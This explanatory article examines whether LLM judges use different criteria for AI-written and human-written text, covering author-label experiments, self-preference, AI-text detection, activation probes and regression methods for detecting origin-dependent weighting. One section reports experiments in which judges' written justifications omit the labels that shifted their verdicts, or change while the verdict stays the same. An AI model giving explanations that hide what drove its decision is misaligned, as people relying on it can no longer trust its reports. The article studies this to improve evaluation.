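# Do LLM judges apply different criteria to AI-written and human-written text? Tests and fairness

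## What it means for a judge to use different criteria

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that people prompt or train to score texts or choose between them. Earlier automatic metrics mostly counted the words and phrases that a machine-written text shared with a reference text. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira note in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) that such metrics often agree poorly with people on complex or creative tasks. Hiring people to rate every text is too expensive, whereas LLM judges are cheap and fast. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that in an early test on general chat tasks, strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

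Developers use these judges to compare models on open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists. They also use the judges in training. A model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, which *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes as a baseline, a linear formula turns the judge's rating into the reward. Any quirk in the judge's criteria can then affect how the trained model writes.

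Some LLM judges grade human writing. Researchers have tried them on nationwide school-leaving essays, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports agreement comparable to that of human panels. The role of LLMs in scientific peer review is less clear. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, but these reviews contained no scores or recommendations, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). At ICML 2026, another large conference, some reviewers were banned from using LLMs, and 22.5% of those who answered a survey said they had used one anyway, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Some automated graders are not LLM judges. Texas has used an automated engine on written test answers since December 2023, and state officials stress that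 it differs from generative AI, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026).

The same kind of judge now scores text by people and text by models. A text's origin is whether a person or an AI model wrote it and, if a model, which one. The question is whether a judge's criteria change with origin.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one text and gives it a score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step before rating the text from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one. This ranks the texts but doesn't show how good either one is, since one of two bad essays still wins. The order in which the texts appear can also affect which one the judge picks.

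Comparison has an advantage when the only aim is to rank answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored each answer separately. An LLM grader also matched the attorneys' order better when it compared answers in pairs. However, the experimenters had prompted for answers that were better or worse in every respect, which makes comparison easy. Real answers have different strengths, and a school needs grades as well as rankings.

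A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a description of what earns each score. The rubric that Chae, Kim and colleagues used in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) has four criteria for story ideas (originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability), each scored from 1 to 7. Rubrics make scores easier to compare, but the judge still has to decide how much of each quality a text has and, if it must give one overall verdict, how much each criterion counts. The order of the score options can also affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that some judges lean toward the first option listed and others toward the last.

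### Two essays

Suppose a teacher gives an LLM judge two essays on the same question, one by a student and one by a model, and does not reveal which is which. This is blind judging: the judge gets no author label or other outside information about origin, though the text itself may still give it away. The student's essay has four supporting examples and five spelling errors. The model's essay has three supporting examples and no errors. Suppose also that the judge's scores follow a simple formula:

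score = 4 + (number of examples) − 0.2 × (number of spelling errors)

Both essays get a 7. Examples and spelling errors are features, meaning measurable properties of a text. The weight of a feature is how much the judge's score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the other measured features stay fixed. In both essays, an example has a weight of 1 and a spelling error has a weight of −0.2. The judge therefore applies the same criteria to both, even though they reach the same score with different combinations of examples and errors. The criteria would differ if, say, a spelling error lowered the student's score by 0.2 points and the model's by 0.5.

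Essays by students and models differ in roughly this way. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed 30 Korean essays that three literature and language undergraduates had scored on a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays averaged 18.35 points more than the student essays, and 44.7% of that difference came from two criteria, spelling and a suitably formal register. The students scored higher on creativity of content, with 4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78 for the four models, a difference that the total scores hide. The study is not evidence about blind LLM judges, because the raters were human, only six of the essays were by students, and the raters recorded a guess about each essay's origin while scoring.

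A real LLM judge has no such written formula, so researchers have to estimate its weights from many decisions. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges pick the better response in 50,013 pairs. The team separately asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and then fitted the weights that best predicted the judge's picks from its attribute answers. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that the team analysed. For example, all 19 judges in that analysis found one of two home-workout plans more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found the other more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which was better overall.

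Much of the disagreement between judges is about how much each criterion should count, and the fitted weights differed from judge to judge. Origin-dependent weighting would be the same kind of difference within a single judge, which would use one set of weights for human texts and another for AI texts. Cao and colleagues add that fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, which is true of any weights that researchers estimate from scores.

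### Four claims that get run together

Someone who calls an LLM judge biased toward AI text may mean any of four things. Each can be true while the other three are false:

- The judge scores AI texts higher: it takes half a point off every essay for each spelling error, whoever wrote it, and essays from every model contain equally few errors while students' essays contain more.
- The judge favours its own model's texts: student essays and AI essays both average 7, but among equally good AI essays those from the judge's own model average 7.25 and those from another model 6.75, with every feature counting the same throughout.
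- The judge reacts to author labels: an essay gets 7 under the label "written by a student" and 6 under "written by an AI model", while without labels the judge treats all essays alike.
- The judge gives features different weights in AI and human texts: with no labels in sight, each supporting example adds one point to a student's essay and half a point to any model's essay, yet both groups average 7.

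The score gap is the difference between a judge's average scores for AI texts and for human texts. This gap alone does not show bias, because the AI texts may be better. Checking this requires a reference score, a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, such as blind expert ratings or checked correctness. A judge has an AI-text preference if it favours model-written text in general more than the text's quality warrants. It has a self-preference if it favours its own model's text beyond any AI-text preference. To isolate self-preference, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares the judge's votes for its own poor answers with its votes for another model's equally poor answers. A label effect is a change in a text's score when only the stated author changes. Origin-dependent scoring covers both a score gap that remains at equal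 quality and origin-dependent weighting.

Published work sometimes confuses self-preference with AI-text preference. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked people and one LLM judge to rate 100 human and 100 AI stories blind on 11 dimensions. People saw a significant difference on two dimensions, while the judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11. They call this self-preference, but the AI stories came from five models by five different companies, so at most a fifth could have been the judge's own. By the definitions above, the result points to AI-text preference. The judge also gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six dimensions, including creativity. This bunching of scores at the top of the scale, called a ceiling effect, hides differences among the best texts.

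Labels can also shift a judge's preference toward human writing. In a test of literary style, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that swapping the author labels shifted AI evaluators' choices toward the text labelled as human by 34.3 percentage points, and human evaluators' choices by 13.7. So a judge could prefer AI writing when blind and human writing when told who the author is, and a study that mixed the two conditions might report no bias. A label can also have an effect without mentioning humans. Chae and colleagues had ten models rate lists of story ingredients, and the ratings averaged about 4.9 under the label "your own selection" and about 4.5 under "another language model", regardless of who had made the lists. Without labels, and with controls for quality and for how strict each judge was, self-preference disappeared.

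### Equal averages, different weights

Different weighting is the easiest of the four claims to miss, because it can be true even when there is no score gap. For instance, the judge from the last item in the list might give a student's essay 3 points plus one point per supporting example, and an AI essay 5 points plus half a point per example. If each essay has four examples, both score 7.

| Supporting examples | Student's essay | AI essay |
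|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 |

If essays in both groups contain four examples on average, both groups average 7, so comparing only the averages will show no difference. But if a student wrote an essay, it scores a point lower when it has few examples and a point higher when it has many.

The zero gap also depends on which essays are in the sample. The same judge would favour the students by one point if every essay had six examples, and would favour the models if every essay had two. Finding no gap on polished essays is therefore little evidence of how the same judge would treat rough ones.

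Differences in weight can also cancel out across features. A judge might penalize spelling errors less in student essays but give less credit for their examples, leaving the average score unchanged. To find either pattern, researchers compare how scores change with each feature in each group, usually with a regression model.

### Why the judge's own explanation does not settle it

Most judges write a justification along with the score. This justification shows which criteria the judge used only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the features that determined the verdict. Several experiments suggest that justifications are often unfaithful.

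In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of texts, swapped the labels and checked whether the judge's written explanation mentioned them. When they swapped the dates 1950 and 2025 between pieces of creative writing, the choices of one judge, Claude-3-Haiku, shifted by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. With labels such as "human" and "LLM", none of the six judges mentioned the label in more than 2% of cases. These are older models, and newer ones may mention the labels more often. Still, the experiment shows that we can't conclude a cue had no influence just because the judge's explanation doesn't mention it.

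A judge's explanation can also change while its verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models on pairs of summaries and found that misleading labels led to substantially different explanations even when the choice was unchanged. Requiring the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not solve the problem. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the probability of a verdict in its favour rose by 9 to 14 percentage points under that procedure, compared with 4 to 11 when the judge gave only a verdict. The shift fell to 2 points or less under a stricter procedure, which required the judge to write notes with quoted evidence first and did not allow it to revise them afterwards.

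The rubric is also an unreliable guide to what moved the score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed either the criterion or the answer, and judges often failed to change their decision accordingly. Judges also blur criteria together, such as fluency and relevance, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). If a judge praises an essay's vivid detail, that is a reason to test whether detail affects the score. The test has to use the scores themselves, either by changing the detail and scoring the essay again or by comparing the scores of many essays that differ in it.

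Several questions remain. Can a judge that sees no label tell who wrote a text? How can a test distinguish a judge that gives one group higher scores from one that weights the criteria differently, and what else can produce the same pattern? What have experiments found, both for AI text in general and for a judge's own text? When, if ever, would different criteria be fair, and what should people do if they rely on AI raters for AI-written content?

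## Whether a judge can be blind to who wrote a text

Blind judging, as defined above, only means that nobody tells the judge who wrote the text. People usually expect more of the word. A teacher who covers the names on a pile of exams wants grades that don't depend on the names, and covering them achieves this only if the teacher doesn't recognise the handwriting. For an LLM judge, there are three conditions to separate:

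- No label: the judge receives the text without any statement of its origin.
- No recognition: the judge could not tell the origin if someone asked.
- No use: the judge's score does not depend on anything in the text as a sign of origin.

Under the no-use condition, a judge can grade a feature of the text as long as it doesn't use that feature as a sign of origin. Spelling errors suggest a human author, so a judge that ignored every cue to origin would have to ignore spelling. A judge that takes off 0.2 points for each error, whoever wrote the essay, meets the condition. It fails if it treats the errors as evidence that a student wrote the essay and then grades the rest more gently.

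A judge might recognise an AI essay and still grade it like any other. Another might give the wrong answer when asked who wrote an essay, even though its scores vary with signs of origin.

Most studies that call their judging blind only hide the label saying who wrote each text. In the blind condition of *The human-authorship halo*, for example, the judges saw two passages called A and B. Chae and colleagues went further and removed style altogether by having models pick 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing. Even so, a simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

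### How well models recognise AI text

The broadest evidence on recognition comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026). The study gave models a single text and a plain prompt, with no tools, web access or examples, and asked how much of the prose and of the ideas came from AI. It tested 72 models on 860 documents from 24 public datasets, which included student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. It also tested ten of the models on the full set of 36,427 documents.

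Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained to identify AI writing, also detected 97%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged about one in a thousand texts by people. All three LLMs did worse when a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, recognising the prose as AI in 81% to 83% of cases, but some of these edits were very light. The LLMs may have seen some of the public datasets in training, but on 200 stories from after their training cutoffs, accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

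The strongest models can often tell which lab's AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues generated new stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight labs. It almost never named the exact model if that model was from 2026. The three best detectors also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. If a Claude judge favoured texts it attributed to Claude, Kimi K3 might benefit too.

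Human authors are not reliably anonymous either. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewers who wrote 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

LLMs have only recently become good at telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text. On the 860-document sample, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 55%, where always answering "human" would score 50%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 75%, and Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 94%.

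So "blind" describes different situations in studies from different years. When essays are unlabelled, a leading 2026 judge can usually identify the ones a model wrote, but a 2024 judge rarely could. A preference that depends on explicit recognition therefore had little chance to appear in GPT-4o, and a study that finds no AI-text preference in that model is weak evidence about Fable 5.2. If the newer judge does show a preference, its preferences may have changed, or it may only be better at recognising AI text. Studies of blind judging should report how well their judges recognise the origin of the texts they judge.

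Results on one kind of text may not carry over to another. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial models from earlier in 2026 judged short German chat messages. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages, but GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Opus 4.6's confidence ratings were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. It rated a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where chance is 50%.

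### Origin signals inside the model

As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These can contain information about the text's origin that the model's answers don't show. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and trained a probe for each model to tell its summaries from the BBC's own. Even when the model received a summary without the prompt that had produced it, the probes ranked an AI summary as more AI-like than a human one about 99% of the time. A simpler method, based on how unpredictable a text is to the model (its perplexity), worked nearly as well with the prompt. Without the prompt, it was near chance for three of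 the models, and for the fourth it usually ranked human summaries as more AI-like.

Ardoin and colleagues call this self-recognition. But the experiment compared each model's summaries only with human ones, so the probes may have detected AI text in general. They may also have learned the BBC's house style.

House style is a less likely explanation for the results in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The probes worked across domains, languages, writing models and tasks, and came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 example texts. Texts that an AI had edited more heavily also tended to score higher on the probe.

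Both teams mainly used Llama models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. When Desai and colleagues simply asked the much larger Llama 3.1 70B who wrote the prose in each document, it was right for only 30.5% of documents, slightly fewer than if it had always answered "human". The texts and models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Laubrock found the same difference between probes and answers within single models. In six open-weight model families, probes separated human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the answers worse on average.

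An older judge that can't identify a text's origin may therefore still be sensitive to it. But a successful probe only shows that the information is present. The researchers trained the probe to find it, and the judge's score may not depend on it.

### Experiments with labels

The largest label effects come from *The human-authorship halo*, which used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. 556 people and 13 models chose which version better fitted the named style when the texts had no author labels, true labels or swapped labels.

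| Labels | People who chose the AI version | Models' choices of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

True labels lowered the models' preference for the AI versions by about 20 percentage points compared with no labels, and swapped labels raised it by about 15. The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI label read "written by an award-winning AI", which suggests that the prestige of the name "Queneau" did not cause it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions by all 14, and swapping the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

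One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The models chose that version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often when it had the false label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31. The samples are small, but the models seem to have applied a checkable rule more loosely when the supposed author was human.

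The models' explanations also changed with the labels. When a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favour the other text in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% when it discussed clarity. The models seem to change their criteria depending on the stated author, but they wrote their explanations after choosing, so they may have found new reasons for a choice that the label had already changed.

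*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found much smaller effects. Four models each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten source conditions: no source, "a person", a person from China, France or the US, "an LLM", or one of the four models by name. This gave 192,000 ratings. Compared with no source, the label "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85% for Mistral, 0.53% for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34% for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6% for o3-mini. The label "a person" also slightly lowered agreement for the first three.

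Differences between the two tasks could explain much of the contrast. When a judge must choose between two texts it rates about equally, a tiny change in either rating can flip the choice. The Zurich ratings were mostly above 90%, so a label could not have raised them much.

The source's nationality mattered far more than whether it was human or AI. Deepseek Reasoner rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models rate a statement partly by how well it fits the views they associate with its source. A label can thus change the judge's criterion from whether a statement is reasonable to whether its supposed author would say it.

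In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), information about the source biased people more than it biased LLMs when they judged logical fallacies.

The two labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment, "your own selection" and "another language model", both refer to an AI. Each judge scored 40 pairs of lists that it had rated almost equally when blind. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above the blind level and the other label lowered scores below it. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

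In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty and excitement ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by about 0.1. A label can therefore move ratings on different criteria in opposite directions.

### Why labels and unlabelled text can point in opposite directions

Unlabelled AI text often scores higher than human text, as a later section shows, while the label "AI" more often lowers scores. These findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Without a label, the judge responds to the text, and AI text tends to be fluent and free of errors. A label adds the judge's associations with the word "AI". Suppose a judge gives an AI essay 8 and a student's essay 7 without labels, and an AI label lowers a score by half a point. The labelled AI essay then gets 7.5, which is still higher than the student's 7.

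*The human-authorship halo* attributes the penalty to training, because the phrase "AI-generated" may often appear next to criticism in the training data and preference training teaches models to treat human judgment as the standard. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. It is also incomplete, since Chae and colleagues' judges gave higher scores to lists labelled as the judges' own, and that is also an AI label.

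The text stays the same in a label experiment, so a label effect shows only that the judge responds to the stated author, not that it uses cues in the text. A judge might mark down everything labelled "AI" and still be unable to identify unlabelled AI texts.

A judge may use cues in the text to tell who wrote it even if labelling the author doesn't change its scores. If it already recognises an AI essay and marks it down, a true label gives it no new information, and it may disregard a false one. This matters more for leading 2026 judges than it did for GPT-4o.

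The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's study, recommends running each evaluation twice, with and without the source. This is a good way to catch a label effect, but it has the same limit, because any cues in the text are present in both runs. The summary's title also overstates the result. The judges agreed closely when they saw no source, but they could all share a bias, and the study included no human-written statements, so it could not have revealed a bias in favour of AI text.

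### Recognising origin without acting on it

Judges might act on a text's origin because the information is available early in the model's processing, so the computation that produces the score can use it. Training could also have rewarded this, for instance if human raters disliked text that sounded like AI. However, a model's activations carry plenty of information that doesn't affect a particular answer. For example, a model may be able to identify a text's language without preferring one language when it checks a sum. A detection prompt also tells the model to look for origin, while a grading prompt doesn't.

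Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in their blind experiment, even though a classifier could often identify the source. This fits the second view, but Chae and colleagues suggest that the signal may have been too weak for the judges to recognise and act on. A better test needs to measure what the judge itself can recognise.

One way to do this is to ask for the judge's guess separately:

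1. Collect texts by people and by models, each with a reference score.
2. Have the judge score every text with its usual rubric, without mentioning AI or authors.
3. In a new session, ask the same judge to guess each text's origin. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a suitable scale, from 1 for "Definitely Human-Written" to 5 for "Definitely AI-Generated".
4. Check whether the guess predicts the score among texts with the same reference score and the same actual origin.

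The sessions must be separate because a question about origin could affect the score, and a score could affect the guess. The last step amounts to fitting a formula such as

score = a + b × (reference score) + c × (1 if AI-written, 0 if human-written) + d × (origin guess)

Here *d* is the change in score that goes with one more step towards "AI-generated". Suppose experts gave two groups of student essays a 7, and the judge's average guess was 2 for one group and 4 for the other. If the judge scored the groups 7 and 7.5, *d* would be 0.25. The formula includes actual origin because *d* would otherwise also reflect every unmeasured difference between human and AI texts. Texts whose origin the judge guesses wrong are especially informative.

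A positive *d* still doesn't prove that the judge uses origin. The main confound is that the same features can affect both its score and its guess about who wrote the text. In Desai and colleagues' study, models often cited hedged claims and explicitly stated morals as signs of AI. If a judge likes explicit morals in anyone's stories, its scores will rise with its guesses that a story is AI-written, even if it ignores origin when scoring. Researchers can control for features they have measured, or rewrite the texts to change those features directly, but they can't do either for features they haven't thought of.

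Errors in the reference score create a similar problem. If the experts missed a difference in quality, and the better essay also looks more like AI, the judge may score it higher simply because it is better. The judge may also classify an essay as AI-written because it seems too good for a student.

A *d* near zero is also hard to interpret. The judge may penalize AI authorship but reward the features that suggest it, so that the two effects cancel, or its guesses about authorship may be inaccurate. Laubrock's results show that a model's answers can omit or even reverse information in its activations. Researchers should check that the guesses beat chance on the texts being judged, and use a graded scale, since a yes-or-no answer can hide a useful signal. With open-weight judges, a probe can provide a second estimate of what authorship information the activations contain.

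The judges that are best at recognising AI text cause the opposite problem. If a judge mistakes only one human text in 9,687 for AI, its guesses almost always match the actual origin, and the formula can't separate the two. AI-edited human texts are more useful here, because the amount of editing varies and even the best models misjudge some of them.

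## How to tell a higher score from a different weight

In the formula at the end of the last section, each influence on the score had the same coefficient for all texts. That formula could detect a judge that adds points to texts it classifies as AI-written, but not one that gives less weight to originality in AI texts than in human ones. Detecting a difference in weight requires one more term, which statisticians call an interaction.

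### The basic model

For a single feature, the model is

score = a + b × feature + c × AI + d × (feature × AI) + error

AI is 1 if a model wrote the text and 0 if a person did. The letters *c* and *d* have new meanings here:

- *a* is the average score of a human text in which the feature is zero.
- *b* is the feature's weight in human texts.
- *c* is the gap in level: how many more points an AI text gets than a human text when the feature is zero in both.
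- *d* is the difference in weight. The feature's weight in AI texts is *b* + *d*.
- The error is whatever the other terms leave over, including random variation in the judge's scores.

If *d* is zero, AI texts get *c* extra points however much of the feature they have. Otherwise, the gap between AI and human scores changes as the feature increases.

The gap can even change direction, as it did in the earlier table of essays with two, four and six supporting examples. With two features, the direction depends on how they combine. Suppose a judge scores texts on a 10-point scale, and researchers measure originality on a scale from 0 to 10 and length in hundreds of words. They find these averages:

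human texts: score = 2 + 0.5 × originality + 0.1 × length

AI texts: score = 3 + 0.2 × originality + 0.3 × length

Here *c* is 1, and *d* is −0.3 for originality and +0.2 for length.

| Originality | Length | Human text | AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Whether this judge favours AI-written or human-written text depends on the text's length and originality. It scores AI-written texts higher than human-written ones when both are long and conventional, but lower when both are short and original. At originality 6 and length 4, the two get the same score.

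The value of *c* is easy to misread for the same reason. It is the gap for a text with no originality and no words, and no such text exists. If the researchers measured both features from the middle of their data, say from originality 5 and length 3.5, *c* would drop from 1 to 0.2 and both values of *d* would stay the same. Reporting the gap at a few realistic combinations of features is clearer.

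In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained several automated scorers on human essays, then compared the scores they gave to 15,437 human essays and 3,023 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models much smaller than today's LLM judges, scored the GPT essays 10–15% higher on average, while older kinds of scorer scored the human essays much higher. The statistical model let the gap between human and GPT essays vary with the scorer and the genre, but it had no interaction between origin and length, so length had the same weight for both. It could therefore detect a gap between essays of equal length, but not whether a scorer rewards length more in GPT essays.

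### Several features and repeated scores

With more features, each one gets its own *b* and its own *d*:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × AI + d₁(x₁ × AI) + d₂(x₂ × AI) + … + error

Researchers should first test all the *d* terms together, by fitting the model with and without them and checking whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Testing them one at a time makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if every *d* is zero.

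If the joint test is significant, the next step is to test each feature separately, correcting for multiple tests. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, started with 47 features, merged those that rose and fell together, and then controlled the false discovery rate. Merging helps because regression can't reliably separate the effects of two features that almost always occur together.

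The judge can help to choose the features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) asks a judge which of two items is better overall and on which feature the winner is better, then estimates how much each feature contributes to the verdicts. Judges' explanations are often unfaithful, as described above, so this method provides candidate features but not a complete list. Someone other than the judge should then measure the features, because if the judge rates originality, for example, its opinion of the whole text may affect the rating.

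The error term also has to account for similar errors among texts written for the same prompt. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested judges on 3,822 items, made by combining each of 42 questions with 91 pairs of names. If the scores of items from the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, the average of all 3,822 scores would be about as precise as the average of 380 independent ones. Standard errors clustered by prompt allow for this correlation. Because texts for the same prompt tend to share errors, adding prompts usually improves precision more than adding texts to the same prompts.

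A judge may also give the same text different scores on different runs. If it reasons before scoring, each score depends on the reasoning in that run, so Maia Polo and colleagues sampled 50 answers per item from the open judges. Averaging repeated runs makes each text's score more precise, but ten scores for one essay don't show how the judge would score other essays.

Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, had GPT-4o score 5,875 student essays twice. The essays with the lowest first scores did better on average the second time, although nobody had changed them, because some had scored low by chance in the first run. Researchers who sort texts into "good" and "bad" by the judge's own score, and then look at how later scores differ, will find changes that come from this chance variation.

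### A blind judge is one function of the text

Suppose a person and a model write the same paragraph, word for word. A judge that sees no label receives the same input both times, so however biased it is, it must give both the same score, apart from random variation. Origin can therefore affect a blind judge's score only through the text. The AI variable in the regression records the origin, which the researchers know but the judge isn't given.

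Yet in the example, human and AI texts with equal originality and length get different scores. If the difference isn't due to chance or to errors in measuring the features, it has three possible sources:

- An unmeasured feature: the texts differ in something else that the judge rewards, such as clarity.
- A cue to origin: the judge picks up signs of AI authorship and then weighs originality or length differently.
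- A curved rule: one more unit of a feature adds less (or more) to the score when a text already has a lot of it, and one group has more of it than the other.

An unmeasured feature alone could produce the whole example. Suppose the judge has a single rule for everyone:

score = 2 + 0.5 × originality + 0.1 × length + clarity

Clarity here is measured relative to the average human text. In human texts it is unrelated to originality or length, so it averages out and the regression recovers the human formula. But suppose that models write less clearly when they attempt something original, and more clearly when they have room to explain. If the average clarity of AI texts is 1 − 0.3 × originality + 0.2 × length, adding this to the judge's rule gives 3 + 0.2 × originality + 0.3 × length, which is the AI formula. The judge values originality equally in all texts, but the regression gives it a lower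 weight in AI texts because original AI texts are less clear.

A judge that uses cues about whether a person or a model wrote the text could produce the same numbers. It might recognise a model's style and give less credit for an original idea, assuming the model borrowed it. This judge also applies a single function to every text, but it treats part of the text as evidence about the author, so it fails the no-use condition from the previous section, which the judge that rewards clarity meets.

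Both judges show origin-dependent weighting by the definition used here, because the weight of a *measured* feature differs between the groups. But most people who say that a judge applies different criteria to AI text mean that it uses a cue to origin, and regression alone can't show whether it does. In the clarity example, measuring clarity and adding it to the model would make *d* zero, but some features will always be unmeasured, and they could produce the same effect.

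### Human ratings of the same texts

Comparing the LLM judge with human raters can narrow down the explanation. If people also give less credit for originality in AI texts, something about those texts is probably responsible, such as a lack of clarity. If only the LLM judge gives less credit, the cause is how the judge responds to the texts.

Researchers put both sets of ratings into one model, with a variable that is 1 for the LLM judge and 0 for people. The three-way term, which multiplies judge, origin and feature, measures how the judge's difference in weight between AI and human texts compares with people's. Suppose the weight of originality falls from 0.5 in human texts to 0.2 in AI texts for the judge, and from 0.5 to 0.3 for people. The differences are −0.3 and −0.2, so the three-way term is −0.1, and people's drop is two-thirds as large as the judge's. The scores need to be on a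 common scale first, because if one side spreads its scores twice as widely, all its weights double.

Maia Polo and colleagues made a simpler comparison, of how LLM judges and people respond to features of a text, without comparing AI-written and human-written text. They treat a judge's score as a rescaled version of the score people would give, plus a correction for each feature. They applied this to six judges and two sets of model-written responses. Relative to people, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores in both sets. Other researchers had found that LLM judges favour length, but these findings can both be true, because a judge can reward length and still reward it less than people do. The data were observational, so the corrections describe associations and may reflect features that the team didn't include.

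*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares the scores that human raters and an LLM judge gave to feedback written by teaching assistants and by an LLM. The LLM judge scored the assistants' feedback lower than the human raters did, and the LLM-written feedback higher. This is better evidence of a preference than a gap in the judge's scores alone, because people rated the same feedback. But the comparison uses average scores, so it doesn't show whether the judge weighted any feature differently for the two kinds of feedback.

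Park and Han describe human ratings as the product of a particular group of readers and a particular procedure. For example, raters who often use LLMs may recognise AI text and mark it down. The three-way term would then show a difference even if the judge treated all texts alike. It helps to ask raters to guess each text's origin, but only after they have finished scoring.

### Matched prompts and overlapping features

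If the human and AI texts answer different prompts, a difference in weight may come from the prompts rather than from who wrote the texts. The automated scorer in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) rewarded different features on different questions. That is sensible, since a question that asks for a plan calls for different strengths from one that asks for empathy. But if a study used human answers to the planning question and AI answers to the empathy question, the scorer would seem to weight features differently depending on who wrote the text. Having people and models answer the same prompts, in the same proportions, avoids this problem.

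The two groups also need to overlap in their features. Suppose every human essay has an originality of 6 or more and every AI essay 5 or less. The regression will still return a value for *d*, but that value will depend on an assumption about how each group's scores would continue into a range where that group has no essays. The assumption would be wrong if the judge's scoring rule were curved. Checking the overlap one feature at a time isn't enough, because both groups might include long texts and original texts while only the human group includes texts that are both.

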